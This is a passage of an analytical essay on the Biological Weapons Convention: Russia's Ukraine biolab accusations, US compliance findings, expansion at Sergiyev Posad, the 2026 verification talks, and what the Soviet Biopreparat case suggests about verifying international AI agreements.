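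Russia became the first country to take such a complaint through both treaty procedures. In September 2022 it used Article V to call a formal meeting of the parties in Geneva, where American and Ukrainian officials answered its questions. Most of the governments that spoke backed the United States and Ukraine or found the charges unconvincing, while a few, including Belarus, Cuba and Syria, sided with Russia. The meeting ended without a finding, which would have required consensus.

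Russia then asked the Security Council, under Article VI, to set up an investigation. On 2 November only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. The abstainers included Norway, Ireland and Albania, which had little sympathy for Moscow, so the vote is a poor measure of how many governments thought the charge deserved an inquiry. The UN's disarmament chief had told the Council in March that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but had no mandate or technical capacity to investigate.

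The American government revived the dispute in June 2026. According to RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released material on "longstanding" American funding of more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries. Some of the laboratories studied dangerous pathogens. On 19 June, Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, head of the Russian army's chemical and biological defence troops, called the release further proof that Ukraine had broken the BWC. He said that Russia would pursue the matter in international forums, according to Feshchuk's *Документы нацразведки США подтверждают нарушение Киевом Конвенции о биооружии*, an article for the Russian state news site Vesti.

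Funding for research on pathogens does not prove the charge, because the treaty permits that research and Article X encourages countries to help each other with it. To prove it, Russia would need evidence of a hostile purpose, such as a weapons design, a production order or agent in amounts too large for any diagnostic laboratory to use. Russia has published no such evidence that persuaded the other parties to the treaty.

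These charges are the clearest example of a government suspecting that civilian biology is a front for weapons. Soviet officials had voiced the same suspicion about American universities and companies decades before Biopreparat was exposed, so Moscow did not learn it from the exposure. By the time Russia made the charges, a programme created to open up and convert former Soviet laboratories had given it a list of foreign sites that received American military funding, and the treaty gave the accused no accepted way to clear themselves.

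### What Washington says about four countries

The US State Department (2025) publishes its findings on treaty compliance each year. In the April 2025 edition, which covers 2024, it made four findings under the BWC:

| Country | Finding | Main grounds given in public |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Offensive programme, in violation | Soviet programme "absorbed, not dismantled"; closed military institutes; new building work |
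| North Korea | Offensive programme, in violation | National-level programme; ability to produce agents; no declaration since 1990 |
| Iran | Concerns | Toxin research and other dual-use work, much of it at military-linked bodies |
| China | Concerns | Military research on toxins; no account of a programme that ended in the late 1980s or later |

On Russia, the department went beyond saying that old work had continued and described a "highly capable" programme that could make and deploy agents for a range of military purposes. The public text gives few facts to support this, relying on the closed institutes, Russia's incomplete account of the Soviet programme and laws that make it a crime to disclose information about it. At least some of the wording is old, because the report places Yeltsin's 1992 decree "nearly 30 years" earlier but was issued 33 years after it. Secret intelligence may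 well justify the finding, but outside readers have to take that on trust, as they did in the 1980s.

The finding on Iran comes closest to the problem of Biopreparat's reserve factories. The department wrote that Iran keeps the flexibility to turn legitimate health and defence research into a capability to produce lethal agents if its leaders ask for it, but that it did not know whether they had ordered that this flexibility be maintained. Without such an order, the description fits almost any country with a good pharmaceutical industry. The department acknowledged difficulty distinguishing Iran's permitted work from work the treaty would ban, and based its concern on the sophistication of the toxin research and Iran's capacity to produce on demand.

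The department named two former production sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, that China has never mentioned in its declarations. It also judged that China could probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications. This judgement is about capability and would be true of many countries.

In all four cases, public suspicion rests mainly on military institutes, military-linked universities or state programmes. American officials look for a connection to the armed forces, which was also the best clue to Biopreparat's purpose. They do not seem to have concluded from Biopreparat that every vaccine company is suspect.

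The findings also show the limits of the annual declarations. More than 110 of the 186 parties submitted one in 2024, a record. Russia reported "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research and, according to the department, has never declared any of its Defence Ministry sites.

### New buildings at Sergiyev Posad

One of those undeclared sites is the virus institute at Zagorsk, now Sergiyev Posad. The site, known as Sergiyev Posad-6, is part of the army's 48th Central Research Institute, along with the old military institutes at Kirov and Sverdlovsk. In October 2024, *The Washington Post* published a study of commercial satellite photographs of the site, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet-era bioweapons lab in Russia*.

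Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images show unusual expansion at closed Soviet biolaboratory near Sergiev Posad* summarises a newspaper's findings about construction at the site, which began around May 2022, a few months after the invasion of Ukraine. Builders renovated a Soviet laboratory and laid foundations for ten new buildings. Four of these had an unusual amount of air-handling equipment. Photographs taken before a roof went on showed rooms divided into compartments, and a tunnel led to what appeared to be a separate power plant. Current and former American officials thought these features together suggested laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens.

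They were probably right, and the Russian army hardly disputes it. In April 2024 the institute's head, Sergei Borisevich, told the army newspaper that a "new unique research cluster" would open by the end of the year and help Russia respond faster to biological threats. Andrew Weber, the former Pentagon official who worked at Stepnogorsk, thinks such publicity is a veiled threat, but Borisevich could equally have been boasting about his budget.

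The photographs cannot show what the laboratories are for. NTI's *Russian Biological Facility Build-up Underscores Need for Enhanced Transparency* notes that a laboratory for studying a deadly pathogen "may look identical" to one for turning it into a weapon. Britain and the United States have similar buildings for their own defence research. NTI's comparison of Borisevich's interview with Russia's declarations is more persuasive. Russia announced a new research complex in a newspaper but told the other parties that it had nothing new to declare, so at the very least it is not keeping its promise of openness.

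The Geopost's *Inside A Secret, Expanding Russian Lab Site With A Bioweapons Legacy* (2024), a reprint of an investigation by RFE/RL's Russian Service, reports that the institute spent more on equipment in the last three months of 2021 than in the previous five years combined. Officials made military procurement data secret from 2022. The spending could mean that planning began before the war, or it could be a response to the covid-19 pandemic, then in its second year, when even an army with an entirely defensive interest in viruses would have been buying laboratory equipment.

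The investigators found that a subcontractor for the building fronts had described the site on its website as a "business center". This was probably not part of a careful cover story, because the company also posted photographs of the secret laboratory to advertise its windows. Patents and papers from the Sergiyev Posad and Kirov branches are more troubling. They deal with airborne pathogens, and two scientists who read or discussed them could think of no civilian use for such work. A military defence programme could claim one, since it has to test masks and detectors. The institutes' names don't show the purpose of the work either. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, lists "Scientific Research Institute of Medicine" among the aliases of the 48th Institute's branches.

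Leitenberg told RFE/RL that Russia is "almost certainly" continuing to build biological weapons, and that nearly everyone in an informal group of some 50 specialists from 11 countries would agree. In 2014 he had only presumed that offensive work continued. He also called it an "extremely unfortunate mistake" that in the 1990s the British and Americans chose to visit four Biopreparat laboratories when they could have chosen three military institutes. They probably did not have this choice, since Alibek says the Defence Ministry refused from the start to open anything. Weber says that the United States has "massive quantities" of good intelligence on the institutes. If so, the American finding is based on that intelligence rather than on the photographs.

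Russian secrecy also makes accidents harder to interpret. When an employee of a plague research institute died in 2026, officials gave conflicting accounts, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory* (2026). Plague occurs naturally in Russia and the country needs such institutes, so the death is not evidence of weapons work. But after Sverdlovsk, foreign governments have little reason to accept the first official explanation.

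### The negotiations in 2026

The BWC parties returned to verification only in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group must decide by consensus, and its mandate runs out at the end of 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, covers the group's meeting in Geneva from 17 to 21 August.

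By the end of that week the delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of their draft report, by the UN secretariat's count. Success is further off than that figure suggests, because no state is bound by any paragraph until every state accepts the whole report, and the remaining disputes are long-standing. The draft would create two bodies, one to advise on science and one to organise cooperation. On verification, it would mainly set up another working group and define what that group may discuss. Delegates settled most of that definition on the last day, using words from Article I. They had spent much of the week discussing whether any future arrangement could be legally binding, a point on which the United States had raised questions.

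Russia used the talks to propose, as a transparency measure, that parties declare their military laboratories abroad. The proposal would cover the kind of site that Russia has accused the United States of running, but not Russia's own institute at Sergiyev Posad. A modest declaration rule that covered both kinds of site could do some good, but neither government has shown much interest in one.

Guthrie thinks trade restrictions are probably the most difficult subject. Importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment or materials, and exporting countries want to decide for themselves whether a sale might help someone make weapons. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes the issue as deeply contested after the August session. Distrust of civilian biology has probably had its widest practical effect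 on trade, where it affects countries that simply want to buy fermenters. Exporting countries can cite Biopreparat, which had filled a storeroom at Berdsk with American and British equipment, but Iraq is a stronger example for them because it bought much of its programme abroad.

The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, with a meeting of all the parties the following week and a review conference in 2027. The group's chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, has warned that some decisions might have to wait until the following review conference, in 2032, if they are not made in time. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided in 2022, told delegates that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have privately suggested moving the effort to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The protocol bans only the use of such weapons, so it would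 not have covered Biopreparat's work.

### An AI system to check the treaty

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC and would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not say what information the system would use, who would run it or what would happen when it found something.

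There is little sign of the proposal in the negotiations. CBW Events' day-by-day account of the August 2026 session does not mention it, although the verification talks were the obvious place to present it. AI came up at the session mainly as a danger, when Meyer cited reports that researchers had used it to design viruses not found in nature. American questions about binding commitments are also hard to reconcile with a promise to lead enforcement, unless Washington has in mind a voluntary system or one it would run itself.

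Software could help with part of the job. It could search patents, scientific papers, company registers, shipping records and satellite images from every country at once, which no inspectorate could do by hand. UN inspectors exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme by adding up its imports of growth media, and RFE/RL's reporters found the jump in spending at Sergiyev Posad in public procurement records. Software could repeat both kinds of search for thousands of sites. But Russia responded to the war by making its procurement records secret, and a state hiding a weapons programme could do the same with most of the other sources. Biopreparat's wartime production plans were never in a database that foreigners could search.

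False alarms would be a serious problem even for a very good system. Suppose, using generous invented figures, that it screened 10,000 laboratories and factories, ten of which belonged to weapons programmes, and that it caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged only one honest site in a hundred. It would flag about 109 sites, of which about 100 would be innocent. Someone would then have to visit all 109, ask to see the locked rooms and decide whom to believe. The United States refused to grant that kind of access in 2001, and Russia has never allowed it at its military institutes.

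It is also hard to see how everyone would trust such a system. Russia and the United States disagree about the purpose of the laboratories in Ukraine, even though the facts about their funding are public. If a system were trained on American intelligence, Moscow would see its findings as another American accusation. A system that relied only on governments' own declarations would have found nothing wrong with Biopreparat.

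## What the case can and cannot say about AI

Most proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) concern frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. Such proposals often refer to the BWC, and a few discuss Biopreparat. They usually cite the Soviet violation as proof that a treaty needs inspectors. The case supports this only up to a point, because inspectors visited Biopreparat's institutes in 1991 and left without conclusive evidence of a violation.

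### How writers on AI agreements use the case

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared five security agreements to draw lessons for AI. For each, they described its purpose, its powers, how its members govern it and a case in which a member broke or undermined it. They blamed the BWC's failure to detect Biopreparat on its lack of verification and reliance on self-reporting. They concluded that an AI agreement will need robust checks, such as on-site inspections and continuous monitoring.

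| Agreement | Means of checking | Example of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | International inspectors | Iran's secret programme, which an opposition group exposed in 2002 |
| START treaties on nuclear arms | Satellites, data exchange, mutual inspections | Russia stopped inspections in 2022 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine and short-notice inspections | Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
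| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports | Exchange of information | Russia blocked updates to the control lists |
| BWC | No formal means | The Soviet programme, which defectors exposed |

These examples support a narrower lesson than the one Wasil and colleagues draw. Iran's nuclear programme was subject to inspections, but outsiders brought it to light, as they did Biopreparat. Inspectors then went to look and established that Iran had broken its obligations. Britain and the United States could not do this in 1990. Pasechnik had told them where to look, but they had no right to go there. Even a strong right of inspection can go unused. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which calls the BWC "notoriously violated", points out that no state has ever used the chemical treaty's power to demand a short-notice inspection.

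Self-reporting is also not to blame for most of the period, because BWC parties did not agree to exchange data until 1986, some twelve years after Biopreparat's creation. Until then there were hardly any reports to rely on. American agencies had suspicions in 1975 and a fairly accurate outline of the network by 1985, so the programme was not a complete surprise. Wasil and colleagues also repeat the claim that the Soviets prepared some agents for intercontinental missiles, which American intelligence does not believe.

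*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists the BWC among treaties that include third-party verification, but the BWC has none. A reader who trusted the report would take the treaty for a model to copy. The report came out of a workshop that OpenAI and a Berkeley laboratory organised, and its co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

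The workshop's proposals are closer to the BWC's annual declarations than to inspections. One is for developers to publish "system cards", documents that describe what a model is for, its limits and the results of safety tests. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders have trouble checking these and that a rival state might exaggerate or under-report what its models can do. A government that does not want to cooperate with such a system can answer as Russia did, with "nothing new to declare".

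In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how a limit on AI should end and looks at how older treaties handled the question. Finke discusses the BWC mainly for its exit clause. The treaty has no end date, but a party can leave on three months' notice by citing "extraordinary events", though none ever has. Finke mentions the accusations of cheating and Yeltsin's admission, but does not name Biopreparat or discuss why a state that had decided to break the treaty stayed in it. The Soviet Union probably stayed because withdrawing would have revealed that decision.

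The case casts doubt on one of Finke's assumptions, that great powers would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. Such damage depends on other governments finding out and saying so in public. After Pasechnik defected, the British and American governments kept his evidence private because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev. By then the Soviet Union had been cheating for about fifteen years, with very little damage to its reputation.

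### Civilian and military models

AI most resembles biotechnology in how hard it is to tell from the equipment what it is for. Hickey (2024), who wrote *The GPT Dilemma* at OpenAI, applies Vaynman and Volpe's ideas of distinguishability and integration to foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Hickey finds that these models spread easily through an economy and that their civilian and military uses are fairly hard to tell apart.

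Hickey looks for differences at four stages: the inputs, the finished model's abilities, the product built around it, and its deployment. The inputs are data, algorithms and computing power, which are useful for almost anything. The same computers can simulate the climate or a military campaign. A model trained to help doctors with diagnoses could help medics sort casualties on a battlefield. Software that plans deliveries for a company could also plan them for an army, and a model that answers customers' questions could be adapted to analyse intelligence.

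Biopreparat's reserve factories needed days or weeks to switch to weapons production, and at some plants the visitors of 1993 and 1994 found hardened buildings and space for filling lines. An army that adopts a commercial AI model may need no special building, which would make military use harder to detect in that respect than it was in the Soviet case.

A military adopting a general-purpose model would still have to test it under military conditions and make it work with existing equipment. Hickey counts these as costs of conversion, and higher costs make it easier for outsiders to distinguish military from civilian use. Hickey therefore suggests, among other things, restricting particular weapons platforms. A rule about what a missile or drone may do would not restrict the general-purpose model itself, though someone would still have to check the software inside the weapon.

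Military ties were the best clue to Biopreparat's purpose, but they would not work well as a clue for AI. It is very odd for a drug company to have a general in charge and army officers in civilian clothes, but not for an AI company to have a defence contract. Hickey mentions two products, Scale AI's Donovan and Palantir's AIP, that were already being tested for battlefield planning in 2024. If honest companies commonly work for the armed forces, an inspector who finds such a link learns very little about whether a particular company is helping to break a treaty.

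### What inspectors would see

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares the fermenter, which may be making beer, vaccines or weapons agents, with a cluster of advanced computer chips. The same cluster may serve commercial products, scientific research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Daley imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare in advance any very large training run (the long computation that produces a model from data) and let the other side monitor it.

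To check that a run stayed within its declared size, the monitors might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. The answers would also reveal how fast the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Daley takes this problem from Coe and Vaynman, and thinks AI could make it self-reinforcing. A state that fears spying would hand over less data. The other side would then be less sure that the state is complying and would ask for more access, which would allow more spying.

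Something like this happened during the visits to Russia, where each covered object made the visitors more suspicious, although those hosts were hiding a violation. Daley's loop could wreck an agreement even if both states were complying.

AI also adds a problem that Pfizer did not have in 1994, when it worried about what its Russian visitors might see during their visit. A state that hands over records of its chip use has to worry about what a much better AI system might work out years later by combining those records with satellite images, data on electricity use and job advertisements.

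Daley's answer, which he calls filterability, is that the monitoring equipment should reveal whether a state has kept the rule and as little else as possible. The inspected state should also be able to check what the equipment recorded. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited test tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a determined government. The American missile sensor of the 1980s is a precedent, but Kelly's teams had nothing comparable for fermenters. If engineers can build such an instrument for chips, AI will be easier to inspect than biotechnology in this respect.

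Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement (on the spread of nuclear weapons, on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and on nuclear tests) and found no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system for each. States also accepted substantial intrusion. Nearly all disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Baker concludes that the secrecy, cost and legal problems of checking AI chips could be reduced to levels governments have managed before, if researchers first develop secure and affordable ways to inspect the chips.

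A treaty's known violations may not be its only ones. In 1978 the BWC's public record showed no violations, though Biopreparat was already four years old. The nuclear record is much better evidence, because inspectors were looking for violations and caught the few serious ones that are known. But Baker also reports that an earlier inspection system, designed mainly to check the sites that governments had declared, repeatedly missed secret ones. The chief American negotiator raised the same objection to the BWC protocol in 2001, saying that a cheat could "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities".

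Baker advises starting with a limited system and strengthening it later, as governments did with nuclear inspections after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite them. The parties to the BWC have been discussing verification since 1991, which suggests that this strengthening may not happen. One difference is that the nuclear treaty already had inspectors whose powers governments could extend, while the BWC had none. This supports Baker's view that even a weak inspectorate is worth having early.

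### Counting computers

Training a frontier model is much easier to notice than growing bacteria. It takes thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers, and the site needs a great deal of power and cooling. Finke cites construction times from Epoch AI, a research institute. The fastest planned build of a one-gigawatt data centre, which would draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, is 12 months. The quickest completed frontier site took about four months.

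Seeing a facility is not enough to know what it is used for. American satellites could see Omutninsk, but American analysts still cleared it. Likewise, a photograph of a data centre shows its size but not what its computers are doing.

AI is easier to control in this respect because a treaty could limit the size of training runs regardless of their purpose. The BWC could not sensibly limit the quantity of bacteria in the same way, because bacteria multiply. The closest biological equivalent is UNSCOM's count of the growth media that Iraq had imported, which worked very well. Chips are in some ways better suited to such a count, because they are expensive and last for years, whereas bacteria use up growth media.

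*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is less optimistic. It argues that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, while nobody has an equivalent way to detect harmful behaviour by an AI system before it happens. Research on how models work internally has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. This is a good objection to rules about what a model is able or likely to do, but a weaker one to a limit on computing power, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity.

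But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a treaty capped training runs at 100 units of computing, and that better methods each year halved the amount needed for a given level of ability. After three years, a legal run of 100 units would produce a model that would have needed 800 units when the treaty began. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities without another training run if it does more computing each time someone uses it. A state could also split a run among several companies or countries, and monitors would have to work out which pieces belonged together.

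The finished model is harder still to control because it is a set of files that, like a seed culture, can be copied and moved. The United States could pay to dismantle Stepnogorsk because the fermenters stayed where they were. A state accused of training a banned model could already have copies elsewhere. Daley writes that detecting a banned run only after this point provides "information, not a warning". The copies might not stay completely hidden, because running a large model at scale takes many chips, but tearing down the original data centre would achieve very little.

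Checks on AI would therefore have to work during training, which may last only a few months. A delay of a year or two in getting access to Biopreparat would have mattered much less, since its factories and most of its staff would still have been there.

### No ban, and private companies

Biopreparat needed a cover story because its main work was illegal from 1975. But governments have not agreed to a comparable ban on military AI. Finke describes efforts to reach an agreement on AI development as still in very early stages. According to Shoker and colleagues, the 2023 UN talks on conventional weapons focused on what governments classed as weapons, which left out many general-purpose AI systems.

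An army that wants to use AI can therefore say so. It will still hide how good its systems are, as armies do with radar and submarines, but it has no need to disguise the whole project as civilian work, as the Soviet Union did. For now, the Soviet case is of limited use for understanding what governments are doing with AI. It would become much more relevant if they agreed to a limit, because some of them would then have a reason to hide their work.

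States cheating on an AI agreement might also try harder than Moscow did. Many governments thought biological weapons were nearly useless, which is one reason the BWC was possible, whereas the leading powers all want advanced AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading verification alone. By comparison, Pasechnik put Biopreparat's whole budget at 100 million roubles a year.

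James Lewis, in the CEPA commentary, thinks that calls for an AI treaty are premature. He argues that governments would first need a shared sense of the danger, as the nuclear powers had after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that nobody understands AI well enough to set lasting thresholds. He adds that a state may propose thresholds that catch only its rivals, as China did in talks on conventional arms. He does not consider AI a weapon, and he thinks it is best for now to amend existing agreements, including the BWC. His point about thresholds is strong. But one addition he considers, a promise not to use AI to develop germ weapons, would have the same weakness as the BWC itself.

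Private companies develop most frontier models, and a government would find it harder to run a secret programme inside one of them for fifteen years without anyone outside noticing. Biopreparat was a state body whose managers answered to the army, and its scientists could not easily leave. An AI company has investors and customers, and its employees can resign and talk to reporters.

Private ownership is not much of a guarantee, however. South Africa ran Project Coast through private companies, which hid the state's role fairly well. An AI company would also have real commercial secrets to protect from inspectors, whereas Biopreparat's hosts had to pretend that they did in 1991. A government that was cheating through the company could use the company's objections to resist inspection.

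### Relying on informants

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China each use intelligence services to check on the other, alongside a joint technical body. The agreement would protect whistleblowers and could offer asylum to informants. The paper cites American precedents, including a 1949 law that lets the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law that set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union.

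This asylum proposal fits the Soviet evidence better than a plan that relies on inspectors alone, because Kelly's teams depended heavily on what Pasechnik had told them. The obvious risk is that informants will fabricate claims, as Curveball did, since an asylum scheme rewards people for having something to tell. Inspectors would need to check what informants say before any government acted on it.

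Timing is a bigger problem. Pasechnik defected about fifteen years after Biopreparat began. A company can build a data centre and train a model in it in a small fraction of that time, so an informant in an AI project would have to come forward within months to be much use. A secret project that used AI for much of its research might also employ fewer people who could reveal it.

### What governments have said

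Web and news searches turn up no government that has cited Biopreparat in discussing AI, though an official may have done so in private or in a document that such searches miss. In 2025 President Trump described AI as a tool for enforcing the BWC, but he did not suggest that the treaty's history held lessons for limiting AI. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expect the use of AI in enforcement to include genetic surveillance.

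The United States and China have begun to talk about limits on AI. According to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026), President Xi Jinping urged in September 2026 that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

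Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a full Reuters account of the interview, quotes no written agreement and no Chinese official.

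The Reuters account does not describe any means of checking either. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Its scope is also unclear. Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major military actions", which would leave out a great deal.

It would also be very hard to verify. An inspector would have to see how an army's command systems work, which armies are very reluctant to show a rival, and then judge whether the officer who approves a strike is making a decision or just pressing a button. Counting chips would not help. The two sides could use the new channel to ask each other about an incident, but only if both choose to. Shoker and colleagues recall that in February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese army refused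 a hotline call from the American defence secretary.

American policy on chips may be better evidence of what Washington believes. In the week of Bessent's interview, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. An official might support these controls because Biopreparat showed that a civilian buyer can be a front for an army, but could just as easily support them to keep America's lead. Bessent gave the second reason, saying that the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

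Governments could also draw opposite lessons from the Soviet case. One might conclude that it should sign no AI agreement without inspections. Another might conclude that it could get away with breaking one, because the Soviet Union broke a treaty for well over a decade, mostly behind civilian institutes, and its rivals kept quiet when they found out. No government has publicly drawn either lesson, but one that had drawn the second would have reason to hide it.
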